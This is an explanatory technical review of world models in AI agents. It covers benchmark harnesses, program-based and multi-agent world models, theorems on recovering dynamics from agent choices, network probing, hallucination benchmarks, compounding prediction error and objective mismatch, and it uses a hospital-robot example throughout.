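| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The dispute over harnesses began with an earlier model. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that retained reasoning and compression had tripled the scores of GPT-5.6 Sol. With these settings, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. News reports later compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these figures come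 from different harnesses, and that TNW's own coverage had made the same comparison. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still far above Sol's 7.8%.

The same network produced the results in both columns. Astra could evidently work out nearly all the rules and goals, but it lost part of that knowledge when it kept only its notes. An agent's model of a task includes whatever it remembers about the rules, so a poor summary can leave that model wrong or incomplete even after the agent has inferred the rules correctly.

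With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra also used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, so it didn't succeed just by trying everything. However, the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, and ARC Prize notes that they don't represent how open-ended the real world is. In a hospital, for example, rules have exceptions, and staff sometimes disagree about them.

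Astra recorded the games' mechanics in its own shorthand, with object positions, rules and ordered plans. In another test setup, where it could run code, it wrote separate programs for a maze game's navigation, combat and moving patrols, and a fourth that compared its predictions with what it observed.

### Models written as programs

*WorldCoder* (2024) uses a language model to write a world model as a single Python program that predicts the next state, and to repair the program when a prediction fails. This needs little data, but in a complicated environment it is hard to find one program that describes everything. *PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025) splits the task into hundreds of small programs, each of which describes one regularity, such as "touching a skull kills the player".

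The language model writes these programs from short stretches of recorded play. Each program, or expert, gives a probability distribution over the next observation, and the system multiplies them:

p(oₜ₊₁ | history) ∝ Πᵢ pᵢ(oₜ₊₁ | history)^θᵢ

The weight θᵢ determines how much expert i counts. Suppose one expert gives the robot an 80% chance of a short stop and a 20% chance of a long one. When a mop is in view, a second expert gives a 10% chance of a short stop and a 90% chance of a long one. With equal weights of 1, the products are 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for a short stop and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for a long one, so the combined probability of a long stop is 69%. Raising the mop expert's weight to 2 increases it to 95%. When no mop is in view, the mop expert gives both outcomes the same probability and leaves the first prediction unchanged.

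Training fits the weights to the recordings and deletes experts whose weight drops too low. When new data arrive, the language model writes more experts. Each expert works from the full history instead of a shared latent state, so the system can add a rule about falling without rewriting the rule about dying.

Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested the system on the Atari games Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. It started from a demonstration of less than a minute per game and then practised for at most 3,000 steps. Their comparison includes PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method without a world model.

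| Agent | Pong | Pong with 3 balls and 3 opponents | Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoE-World with planner | −12.3 | −13.7 | 100 |
| WorldCoder with planner | −17.0 | −19.0 | 0 |
| PPO, 100,000 steps | −21.0 | −18.7 | 0 |
| PPO, 20 million steps | 17.0 | 1.3 | 0 |

PoE-World learned much faster than PPO but still lost to its opponent in Pong. In Montezuma's Revenge, it was the only agent to collect the key, although the demonstration never earned a reward. It also collected the key in a rearranged level it had not seen before.

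WorldCoder's program for Montezuma's Revenge had fewer than 100 lines, predicted that the player could fly, and included bullets that don't exist in the game. PoE-World's model had more than 4,000 lines and represented platforms and ladders correctly. Piriyakulkij and colleagues contrast both with Diamond, a neural model that still showed players walking through walls after almost 100 hours of training data.

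PoE-World predicted the complete next observation correctly in only 31% of random frames from Montezuma's Revenge, and planning succeeded in 5 of 9 attempts. Without learned constraints that rule out physically impossible scenes, accuracy fell by only one percentage point, but planning succeeded in 2 of 9 attempts. Average single-step accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a planner can use a model.

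The system needs an object detector because it doesn't learn from pixels. The researchers had to repair an existing detector by hand for each game, so they tested only two. The system also doesn't learn the reward. The detector is the more serious limitation for safety, because if it has no category for puddles, the model is misspecified even if its rules are readable.

### Predicting what people will do

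People don't follow fixed rules as a ball in Pong does. If b is the nurse's next action and o is what she can perceive, the robot's dynamics are a sum over the things she might do:

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b P(s′ | s, a, b) π(b | o)

According to *Multiplayer Interactive World Models with Representation Autoencoders* (2026), most world models treat other agents as part of the environment. They learn the left side of this equation directly, averaging over how people behaved in the recordings. The average becomes wrong when people adapt. After a few near misses, the nurses may start to wait at the door, which changes π but not the floor or the robot. *MetaMind* (2026) adds that one observation can have several explanations. A nurse who stops may have noticed the robot or forgotten her keys, and what she does next depends on why she stopped.

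Multi-agent world models represent the other agents separately. *Building Better Multi-Agent Systems* (Cavolowsky, 2025) gives the example of two quadcopters carrying one heavy load. Air from each one's rotors pushes the other, so neither can predict the load's movement from its own actions alone. *Dreaming Of Others* (2026) splits the latent state into one part for the environment and one for a teammate. Another output infers the teammate's habits from a partial history, and the policy can then practise with different imagined partners.

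To predict what someone will do when they are mistaken about the situation, a model needs their beliefs as well as their habits. *Mental World Modeling* (Fei and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a woman who looks away while someone moves her mug into a cabinet. A model that tracks only objects predicts that she will go to the cabinet, but she will look where she left the mug. The paper's system, MENTIS, uses a language model to describe the physical scene and each person's beliefs, goals and feelings. It removes whatever the person whose action it is predicting can't perceive, simulates the physical and mental results of each possible action, and picks the action with the best score for plausibility, consistency with the person's mind, and social fit.

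Fei and Zhao tested eight language models on 448 short stories in text, images or video. The task was to choose a character's next action from six options.

| Method | Average F1 score |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 63.3 |
| Free reasoning, then an answer | 74.6 |
| MENTIS | 87.9 |
| MENTIS without mental states | 75.8 |
| MENTIS without physical states | 71.4 |
| People | 98.5 |

With GPT-5.6 Sol, MENTIS beat direct answers by 26.4 points on stories about relations between people and by 14.0 points on stories about objects. Fei and Zhao conclude that explicit modelling of mental states is necessary for predicting human decisions. The results don't establish this, because a language model that reasons freely can take beliefs into account without listing them, and a majority vote over six such answers scored 77.9, more than MENTIS without mental states. The results do show that beliefs carry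 information the physical scene lacks, and that writing them down helps. But Fei and Zhao designed both the system and the test, and the correct answers are judgements about fictional characters, not records of what people did.

*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) tests whether explicitly estimating an agent's beliefs helps trained models infer its goal from its movements. One model had to base its prediction on estimates of the agent's beliefs and desires. Another was also trained to predict the same belief and desire labels, but could infer the goal without using its estimates of them. For agents with combinations of beliefs absent from training, the first model identified 51.9% of goals and the second 43.6%. When the agents were also unfamiliar, the figures were 55.9% and 44.9%.

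*COMBAT* (2026), however, trains a world model on the actions of only one agent and finds that the other characters still learn to react, without any explicit mental states. Reacting to a visible move may not require a model of beliefs. The mug example is harder because the woman acts differently in two identical rooms depending on what she saw.

### How an error in one part reaches another

Designers can put all these facets into one latent state, multiply separate predictions as PoE-World does, or connect separate parts so that each uses the others' results. Fei and Zhao take the last approach. With p for the physical state and m for the mental one, their model is

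P(p′, m′ | p, m, a) = P(p′ | p, m, a_phys) · P(m′ | p, m, a_phys, a_ment)

The physical part of an action, a_phys, might be speaking or pointing, and the mental part, a_ment, is what the person means by it. An intention to reassure someone has no physical effect until it becomes speech or a gesture, so a_ment appears only in the second factor. Both factors depend on the full current state, and predicting the physical and mental changes independently lowered the average score from 87.9 to 81.5.

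These connections also pass on mistakes. To find out where errors arise, Fei and Zhao tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 90.7 without help, and replaced its output at individual stages with the correct answer. Correct predictions of the next state added 3.5 points, a correct initial state 2.8, a correct account of what the person perceives 1.7, and correct descriptions of the actions 0.7. These gains sum to 8.7, but correcting all four stages together added only 6.3 because the errors overlap. A misread scene also leads to a wrong prediction of what follows.

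This could become dangerous in the hospital corridor. A cleaner's trolley with a mop on it stands between the robot and the nurse, and the object detector misses it. With no mop in its scene, the model predicts a dry floor and estimates a 10% chance that the robot can't stop in time, when the true figure is 50%. With no trolley blocking the nurse's view, it predicts that she can see the robot and estimates a 5% chance that she will step out, when the true figure is 60%. The predicted risk of a collision is 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%, and the actual risk is 0.60 × 0.50, or 30%. Correcting only the floor estimate would raise the predicted risk to 2.5%, and correcting only the nurse estimate would raise it to 6%. Both estimates are correct for a corridor with no trolley, so retraining the parts of the model that produce them would leave the detector's error in place. Engineers can trace the mistake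 to the detector if the model keeps its list of objects separate from its estimates about the floor and the nurse. If the model used a single latent state, they would find only a confident prediction of a clear corridor.

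## World models found inside trained agents

Many agents have no separate world model. Engineers can train a hospital robot's policy by trial and error alone, and most language models learn to continue text, unlike the specially trained ones described earlier, which simulate a computer. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *Intelligence without representation* (1991) that intelligent behaviour needs no internal model, because an agent can always observe the world directly. A system may still develop a predictor of consequences that nobody designed. If the robot has one, an inspector could extract it and look for mistakes before the robot drives onto a ward. The inspector first has to determine whether the robot has such a predictor or has only learned responses that suit familiar corridors.

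### Recovering probabilities from choices

Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) proved in *General agents need world models* that one can infer the dynamics of a sufficiently capable agent's environment from the agent's choices. The paper also appeared as *General agents contain world models*.

The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, at least two actions and dynamics that stay the same over time. The agent observes the full state and can get from any state to any other. It receives a goal and chooses its actions without randomness. A simple goal specifies a state or action that must occur now, at the next step or eventually. A composite goal is a sequence of simple goals, or a set of alternative sequences of which the agent must complete one. The *depth* n of a goal is the length of its longest sequence. The agent must also be competent, meaning that for every goal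 up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance, where δ is its failure rate.

Suppose an outsider wants to know p, the probability that the robot slides when it brakes on the shiny floor. The outsider gives the robot a goal with two alternatives:

- Honk now, then slide *at most* k of the next ten times you brake on this floor.
- Flash your lights now, then slide *more than* k of the next ten times you brake on this floor.

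The robot can't influence the individual slides, so their number X follows a binomial distribution. Its best chance of success is P(X ≤ k) after honking and P(X > k) after flashing. The robot's first action shows which alternative it has chosen, so the outsider never has to watch it brake. The outsider raises k from 0 until the robot switches from flashing to honking. With 10 attempts and p = 0.3, the chance of success after honking is 38% at k = 2 and 65% at k = 3, so an optimal robot switches at 3. The outsider estimates p as (k − ½) divided by the number of attempts, which gives 0.25. With 100 attempts, the robot switches at 30 and the estimate is 0.295. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state recovers the complete dynamics.

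The error of the recovered probability P̂ has an upper limit:

|P̂(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, a)| ≤ √( 2P(s′ | s, a)(1 − P(s′ | s, a)) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Each attempt adds two parts to the sequence and the first action adds one, so ten attempts require depth 21. For p = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the error limit is 0.15 at depth 21 and 0.05 at depth 201. Even an agent with a high failure rate must have learned accurate dynamics if it is competent at deep enough goals.

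The guarantee is weak for rare events. If one crossing in a thousand ends in a fall, the error limit at depth 201 is 0.0033, more than three times the probability of a fall, so a competent agent may not have learned that the fall can happen. The theorem doesn't cover irreversible accidents, because it assumes that every state can be reached from every other, which is false if a robot can tip over and be unable to get up.

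Agents that pursue only immediate results don't need a world model. They need to know which action is most likely to produce the desired next state, but not how likely it is to do so. If driving slowly keeps a robot upright more often than driving fast, it should drive slowly whether the chances are 99% and 98% or 20% and 10%. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent's optimal choices for such goals can't be used to bound any transition probability. Their proof uses an environment in which all actions have the same effect, so every choice is optimal and gives no information about the probabilities.

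They also tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, using agents that had learned from 500 to 10,000 steps of experience. With 10,000 steps, the average error of the recovered probabilities fell from 0.066 at goal depth 10 to 0.031 at goal depth 600. With 500 steps, it fell only from 0.171 to 0.155, because the procedure can't recover what an agent never learned, even with deeper goals. The average error remained low even though the agents failed completely on some goals, which violates the competence assumption. These agents made their choices using an explicit learned model, so the experiment confirms that the procedure can recover a model known to be there, but not that agents trained without one develop one.

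### Random choices and hidden states

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that choose at random. If the robot tosses a coin to decide between honking and flashing, it succeeds at least half as often as the best agent, whatever p is, because the two chances of success add up to 1. Its choices then reveal nothing, so the extension requires δ to be below ½. The outsider now records which first action is more probable at each k. With m attempts, the error is at most

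√( 2p(1 − p)L / m ) + 2L/(3m) + 1/m, where L = ln( 2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ) )

For 100 attempts, p = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, this gives 0.07, compared with 0.05 for an agent that makes no random choices.

The same limit applies if the agent can't observe the state, even when all states look identical. This is possible because the goals have no deadline. The robot needs knowledge only for its first action, honking or flashing. It can then move at random until it happens to have braked on the shiny floor often enough. Cifuentes notes that the result might not hold if there were a penalty for taking a long time. The goals also refer to true states, so the robot can achieve a goal without ever knowing that it has. If the goals referred only to observations and every state looked the same, an optimal agent would not need to know the dynamics.

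Cifuentes also found that simpler goals are enough for deterministic agents. The outsider can offer the robot a choice between sliding every time in r attempts and never sliding in s attempts, which compares pʳ with (1 − p)ˢ. The error then shrinks as (log n)/n, faster than the 1/√n of the original limit.

### Whether the result counts as a model

A table that listed the right action for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem, although no part of it predicts anything. Richens and colleagues claim only that the policy contains information about the environment's dynamics, not that the agent uses it to plan. An inspector could therefore learn the dynamics from the policy, but the theorem explains little about how the agent reaches its decisions.

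The result also depends heavily on the assumption that the agent is competent. Assuming that a robot always chooses correctly between honking and flashing amounts to assuming that it has the odds right. *General agents contain world models* defends this starting point on the grounds that competence can be measured, whereas other theories assume that agents have internal models. This is reasonable, but the measurements so far come from a 20-state environment, and few people would train a robot on goals like these.

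The theorem's procedure recovers the true dynamics from an agent that succeeds in the real environment, but someone inspecting the agent would be more interested in its mistakes. If we instead assume that the agent acts almost optimally according to its own model, the same procedure recovers that model, including its errors. This assumption presupposes that the agent has a model, so the result can't be used as evidence that one exists.

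Even perfect transition probabilities don't determine which of two changes in the same time step caused the other. An agent can therefore handle new goals in a familiar hospital without a full causal model. According to Richens and Everitt's earlier theorem, it does need one when the hospital changes.

### Looking for a board inside a network

Researchers can also examine a network's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally. The classic example is Othello-GPT, from *Emergent World Representations* (2022) by Kenneth Li and colleagues. They trained a small network of the same kind as a language model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from transcripts of games. The transcripts listed only the moves, without the rules or a picture of the board.

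The researchers then trained a *probe*, a small classifier that takes the activations as input and predicts what is on each square. The probe could recover the board, so the activations contained information about it. To find out whether the network used this information, they changed the activations until the probe predicted a different board, and let the network continue. Its predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. This is stronger evidence than the probe alone, because a probe can decode information that the network doesn't use to make its predictions.

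A probe's results also depend on how researchers describe the state. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports that probes of Othello networks give different results for the ordinary board and for a version that swaps the colours depending on whose turn it is. If a probe can decode several descriptions, its success doesn't show which one the network uses. Even if a network represents the current board, it may not be able to predict how a move will change it.

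### Orbits without gravity

In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on taxi routes in New York, and it learned to give good directions. It failed when streets closed, whereas a network with an accurate map of the streets could have found a way round.

In the 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues instead tested how a network handles a new task after a little extra training. They simulated planets orbiting suns under Newton's laws, recorded the positions at regular intervals, and trained a network to predict the next positions. It predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems outside its training data. They then trained it further on a small dataset to output the gravitational force on a planet at each point. If the network had learned Newtonian mechanics, a few examples should have been enough, but its predicted forces were inaccurate. A program that searched for a formula to fit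 the predicted forces found a different law for each part of the data, all unlike Newton's.

Vafa and colleagues call their general method an *inductive bias probe*. It repeatedly trains a network on small artificial datasets that are consistent with a proposed world model, and then examines how the network extrapolates. When there is a finite number of states and the answers are yes or no, two scores summarize the result:

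- *Respecting state* measures how often the network gives the same answer to two inputs that correspond to the same state, such as two sequences of moves that lead to the same Othello board.
- *Distinguishing state* measures how often it gives different answers to inputs that correspond to different states.

Both scores are necessary, because a network that always answers "yes" respects state perfectly. In Othello, the networks tended to group positions by their legal next moves rather than by the full board. Two boards with the same legal moves are interchangeable for predicting the next move, just as a mopped floor and a polished floor were interchangeable for the encoder trained on reward alone.

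This is consistent with the Othello-GPT experiment. A network may compute the board and use it to find legal moves, yet rely on the legal moves when it learns a new task from a few examples. So finding a state inside a network is weak evidence that the network will use that state in an unfamiliar situation.

### Two models that agree until something changes

The orbit experiment also shows why a model that predicts ordinary cases accurately may still be wrong when conditions change. Suppose a planet circles its sun. One model fits a curve to all the planet's past positions and extends it, much as Kepler fitted ellipses to orbits. A second uses Newton's laws to calculate the sun's pull from the latest positions. Both predict the same circle, so no number of undisturbed orbits can distinguish them.

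Then an impact raises the planet's speed to 1.2 in its direction of travel. The first model, which was as accurate as the second until the impact, is now badly wrong because it continues the old circle at distance 1. The second can compute the new orbit from the positions just after the impact. The planet's energy per unit of mass, v²/2 − 1/r, has risen from −0.5 to −0.28. The semi-major axis, half the length of the orbit, is therefore 1/(2 × 0.28), or 1.786, and the planet will move out to a distance of 2 × 1.786 − 1, or 2.57.

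A list of memorized taxi routes and a street map can give the same directions until a street closes. Training lowers a network's error on the situations in its training data, but what it predicts in other situations depends on its design and on how it receives the data.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that these choices explain the failure with orbits. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals with a separate token for each, so the network had to learn from scratch which intervals were neighbours, and it did so only roughly. A linear probe recovered the coordinates with an R² of 0.86, where 1 would be perfect, and points on a circular orbit appeared as a blurred cloud. Gravity depends on distance, which a network can't calculate reliably without accurate positions. Representing positions more accurately requires more data or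 fewer intervals. In a simpler experiment with waves, the remaining error 1 − R² was roughly proportional to V^1.33 / D^1.15, where V is the number of intervals and D is the amount of data.

Liu and colleagues entered positions as continuous numbers, added noise to the training inputs so that small prediction errors would not build up, and let the network look back only a short way. With only the first two changes, the network learned to fit ellipses. With all three, it developed internal representations of Newtonian forces.

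This is the most direct evidence so far that a general-purpose network can learn the right mechanism as well as the right curve. But the researchers knew what they were looking for. They shortened the network's memory because, under Newton's law, the last two positions are enough to predict the next one. The same restriction would make the robot in the hospital corridor forget the mop. The planets also followed idealized orbits around a fixed sun. Finally, the researchers found the force in the network's representations, which is a different kind of evidence from the correct behaviour on a new task that Vafa and colleagues tested for.

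### What language models get wrong

With commercial language models, outside researchers usually can't inspect the activations, but they can ask questions. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *HalluWorld*, test models on small worlds whose true state a program knows, and count an answer as a hallucination if it contradicts that state. There are five types of question:

- *Perceptual* questions concern something in the current observation.
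- *Memory* questions require tracking changes across earlier observations.
- *Causal* questions concern causes and effects, including what an action will lead to.
- *Uncertainty* questions test whether the model recognizes that it can't determine the answer.
- *Compound* questions combine information from several places or sources.

The benchmark has 839 questions about rooms on a grid with hazards such as fire and flooding, 350 about chess, and 529 about transcripts of software work on a Linux computer. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers for two models that reason in text before answering.

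| Question type | GPT-5.5: grid / chess / Linux | Claude Opus 4.6: grid / chess / Linux |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual | 0.4 / 0.0 / 0.9 | 1.7 / 22.7 / 9.5 |
| Memory | 5.9 / 0.0 / 2.8 | 3.8 / 2.1 / 10.2 |
| Causal | 25.3 / 1.0 / 0.9 | 25.2 / 48.0 / 10.4 |
| Uncertainty | 0.1 / not tested / 23.1 | 3.4 / not tested / 39.4 |
| Compound | 2.7 / 0.0 / 1.9 | 4.7 / 6.0 / 9.4 |

The causal questions come closest to testing a world model. GPT-5.5 got a quarter of them wrong in the grid rooms but only 1% wrong in chess, which is common in training data. A good score in one environment therefore poorly predicts the score in another.

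The chess memory questions provide some of the best evidence that a model can track a state coherently. The model doesn't see the board and has to work it out from a long sequence of moves. GPT-5.5 made no mistakes when it used reasoning, but got 85.4% of the answers wrong without reasoning. It may have tracked the game largely in its written reasoning, whereas Othello-GPT had only its activations.

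More reasoning did not always help. In the grid rooms, it raised Claude Opus 4.6's errors on causal questions from 20.1% to 25.2%. Written information could also make predictions worse. On one causal level, Claude Opus 4.6 without extended reasoning answered 28.4% of the questions wrongly when there was no notice board, and 42.0% when an accurate notice board explained the rules. The text evidently interfered with some questions the model could answer without it.

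Models without reasoning had 256 tokens for their answer, while reasoning models had another 16,000 to think, so part of the difference between them comes from the token budget. For the Linux questions, the models read transcripts of sessions run by an older model, GPT-4o-mini, rather than acting themselves. When reasoning models moved through the grid rooms while answering, their error rates often fell, by up to 13.2 percentage points, although errors on memory and long tasks could increase. The tests predate GPT-6 Astra.

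On the uncertainty questions, a model that claims to know the contents of a file it has never opened may have a wrong model of the computer, or it may have learned to answer whether or not it has evidence. *HalluWorld* measures what models state, which may differ from what they represent internally. Neither statements nor internal representations can replace observing an agent's decisions, since a robot that correctly answers "the floor is wet" may still cross it at full speed.

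## How prediction errors change decisions

A prediction error causes harm only if it changes what an agent does. That depends on how much the error grows over a rollout and how close the competing options are. Wang and colleagues conclude that predictive accuracy alone can't establish that a system is safe.

### How errors grow over a rollout

Each step of a rollout starts from the previous prediction, so it inherits that prediction's error and adds its own. Researchers call this *compounding error*. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites an analysis by Asadi and colleagues (2018) of how fast it can grow. If each single step is off by at most ε, the error after H steps is at most

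ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᴴ⁻¹)

Here L is the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which one step can multiply the distance between two nearby states. Suppose the hospital robot's model misplaces the robot by 1 centimetre per step. If steering always pulls the robot back toward the middle of the corridor, L might be 0.9, and the error after 50 steps stays below 10 centimetres. With L = 1, the error can reach 50 centimetres. With L = 1.1, which might describe a robot that has started to spin, it can reach 11.6 metres.

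The model was equally accurate per step in all three cases. This fits the results of Lambert and Pister (2022), who varied the system, the data and the training on simulated and real machines. In *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, they found that the system's dynamics had the strongest influence on the size and shape of the long-term error. A rollout length that works for one robot may therefore be far too long for another.

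The formula also assumes that nearby states lead to nearby results, and contact between objects breaks this assumption. If the model predicts that the robot's wheel will pass a centimetre to the left of a puddle, but the wheel goes through it, the predicted and actual outcomes diverge at once. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) names contact and sudden changes in dynamics among the conditions that make long rollouts brittle. It lists remedies such as shorter rollouts and uncertainty estimates, but adds that none eliminates the problem. Replanning after every real observation corrects the robot's starting point, but each new plan still depends on a new rollout.

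### How far a predicted return can be off

An error in position is not yet a loss of reward. The *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh proved in 2002, connects the two. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, a preprint from September, derive a version for tasks with a fixed number of steps H, in which each step earns a reward between 0 and R. Let e_r be the largest error in the predicted reward of any step. Let e_p be the largest error in the predicted probability of any event at the next step (the total variation distance). For any fixed policy, the predicted return then differs from the true one by at most

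H·e_r + ½H(H − 1)·R·e_p

The first term adds up H reward errors. The second is larger because a wrong transition can lead the rollout to wrong states at every later step. An error at the first transition can affect the rewards of all H − 1 remaining steps, an error at the second can affect H − 2, and so on, which sums to ½H(H − 1). The effect of transition errors can therefore grow with the square of the horizon, while the effect of reward errors grows only in proportion to it. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) draws the same contrast for tasks with discounted reward.

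If H = 50, R = 1, e_r = 0 and e_p = 0.01, the limit is ½ × 50 × 49 × 0.01 = 12.25, out of a possible return of 50. A model that misjudges each transition by one percentage point can therefore be off by about a quarter of the maximum return. An error of 0.01 in the rewards alone could change the predicted return by at most 0.5.

The figure of 12.25 is a worst case. The gap approaches it only if the model errs by the full amount at every step, always in the same direction, and every error loses all the remaining reward. Zhu and colleagues construct an example that comes close. In the real world, every step after the first earns 1 point, while in the model each transition has a 1% chance of ending all further reward. The two returns differ by about 10.5, less than 12.25 because a rollout that has already ended can't end again, but the formula counts such cases twice. In most real tasks, some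 errors cancel, and many wrongly predicted states earn about as much as the correct ones.

Double counting makes the traditional bound useless over long horizons. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) replaced it with the tightest possible bound for discounted tasks. With DreamerV3's discount factor of 0.997 and rewards of at most 1, no policy can earn a discounted total above 333. For the same transition error of 0.01, the traditional bound allows an error of 1,108 in that total, while the tight bound allows 256. Even under the tight bound, a model with small errors at each step can still be far off on the total.

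The lemma is also less pessimistic than it looks, because e_p is the largest error across all states and actions, whereas training measures the average error on recorded data. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* describes a second version of the lemma that uses this average and adds a term for the difference between the policy being evaluated and the policy that collected the data. If the robot has only ever driven at walking pace, a low average error is weak evidence that the model will be accurate for a plan to cross the ward at full speed.

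The limit on the possible loss doubles when the agent uses the model to choose between policies, because the model's estimate may be too high for the chosen policy and too low for the best one. In the example, the limit rises from 12.25 to 24.5.

### The wet floor in numbers

Return to the robot at the shiny floor. The short route earns 10 points if the robot stays upright and −200 if it falls. The detour always earns 5. With a fall probability p, the short route is worth

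10(1 − p) − 200p = 10 − 210p

The model predicts p = 1%, which makes the short route worth 7.9 points, so the robot takes it. The true probability is 3%, which makes the route worth only 3.7. The detour is better whenever p is above 5/210, or about 2.4%, so the error of two percentage points leads the robot to choose the worse route. It loses an average of 1.3 points per crossing compared with the detour. Over 1,000 crossings, it will fall about 30 times instead of the 10 the model predicted.

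Suppose a pipe has burst, and the model predicts a 60% chance of falling when the true figure is 10%. This error is 25 times as large as the first, but it doesn't change the robot's choice. The short route is worth −116 according to the model and −11 in reality, and the detour is worth more than either. If the detour were closed and the only alternative were a staircase worth −50, the same error would make the robot take the stairs when it should have crossed the floor.

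Zhu and colleagues prove that, however small the transition error, there is a task in which it reverses the agent's choice. They also prove that a model can have the largest error the measure allows and still value every policy correctly. For example, a model might always predict that the lights are on in a corridor where they are always off. It never predicts the complete next state correctly, but if the lights affect neither movement nor reward, it still compares every route correctly. The accuracy a model needs therefore depends on the choice, because an error matters if it shifts the estimated values enough to close the gap between the options.

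### Objective mismatch

The loss that trains a model's dynamics does not include the payoffs of 10, 5 and −200. Training maximizes the likelihood of the model's predictions, so an error on a wet floor counts no more than an equal error on a dry one. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. In their experiments, a higher likelihood of one-step predictions did not always go with better control. A model can be good enough for a task without being accurate everywhere, but it can also be accurate on average and too inaccurate in the few situations that determine success. As a first remedy, the researchers weighted some training examples more heavily than others.

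*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example. Two programs each produce one bit that records success and ten irrelevant log bits. The first program succeeds 80% of the time and the second 30%. On average, 10% of the first program's log bits are 1, compared with 90% of the second's. The world model has to describe all eleven bits of a program with a single rate. The best fit is (0.8 + 10 × 0.1)/11 = 0.16 for the first program and (0.3 + 10 × 0.9)/11 = 0.85 for the second, so an agent that trusts the model always picks the worse program.

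The two objectives conflict in this example because the model is misspecified. Giving the success bit a separate rate would remove the conflict. More generally, a perfect model would satisfy both objectives, so the mismatch between them matters when some errors must remain and training determines which ones.

The evidence is mixed. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, note that an agent may do well with an inaccurate model if its behaviour never exposes the errors, but may also seek out the few states where an otherwise accurate model is wrong. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports studies in which further gains in accuracy improved performance less and less. It also cites a theoretical argument that learning from single steps is optimal for a fully Bayesian agent.

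Lee and colleagues drop the prediction of outcomes. Their software agents write machine-learning programs and must decide which ones to run, when a run can take hours. A world model's forecast uses only the task and the code that the agent already has, so it can't add evidence about which program will score higher. The researchers therefore trained a network, ForeCritic, to pick the winner directly, using 5,000 pairs of programs that had been run. It chose correctly in 79.4% of 12,438 new pairs, compared with 53–62% for general-purpose language models. When neither program had appeared in training, it was right in 71.5% of pairs. In the same experiments, a selector that was right only 56% of the time lowered the final scores of all three agents that used it.

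This approach has a serious weakness for a hospital robot. ForeCritic estimates which candidate will probably win, but Lee and colleagues point out that the likelier winner can have the lower average score. On the wet floor, the short route beats the detour in 97 of 100 crossings but is still the worse choice on average. A selector trained to predict winners would send the robot across anyway. Lee and colleagues also define a version that estimates average reward, which would avoid this mistake, but they did not train one.

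### Good pictures and good decisions

The mismatch is easy to see in video models because their output can look excellent. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) distinguishes *open-loop* tests, which compare generated futures with recordings or rate their quality, from *closed-loop* tests, in which an agent acts on the predictions and its actions affect what comes next. *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (2026) sorts existing benchmarks similarly and adds a group that connects prediction to action.

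*World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tests a dozen or so image and video models in a closed loop. An agent proposes several plans, the world model generates a video of each, and the agent carries out the plan whose video shows the best result, then repeats the process. The table gives success rates for three of the four tasks: recognizing a partly hidden object, finding the place a photograph shows, and handling objects with a robot arm. A vision-language model proposes the plans. "Adapted" means the researchers trained the video model further on actions and observations from the same kind of simulator.

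| World model | Recognition | Navigation | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 35.4% | 44.5% |
| SVD, as released | 57.7% | 40.3% | 44.0% |
| SVD, adapted | 61.0% | 43.1% | 46.5% |
| Wan2.1, as released | 58.3% | 38.2% | 44.0% |
| Wan2.1, adapted | 62.6% | 45.1% | not reported |

Visual quality was a poor predictor of success. Wan2.1 has 14 billion parameters and produces attractive clips, but as released it helped less with recognition than the adapted SVD, which has 1.5 billion. Success rose with what Zhang and colleagues call controllability, the agreement between an intended action and the motion in the video. They measured it by comparing each predicted image with the image that the action actually produced, so accuracy about the effects of actions did help.

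When the vision-language model proposed the plans, the video models barely improved the robot arm's success rate. The largest gain was 2 percentage points, or 4 of 200 attempts, which could easily be chance. The video models helped a weaker proposer much more. A 3D diffusion policy succeeded in 24.0% of attempts on its own and in 44.7% with the adapted SVD, about the same as the vision-language model without any world model. Zhang and colleagues attribute the modest gains over the vision-language model to the difficulty of predicting contact and friction, which also determine whether the hospital robot slips. *WorldArena* (2026) found a similar pattern among newer systems. The commercial video models Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6 had the highest visual scores but showed limited improvement on the measures that matter for robots.

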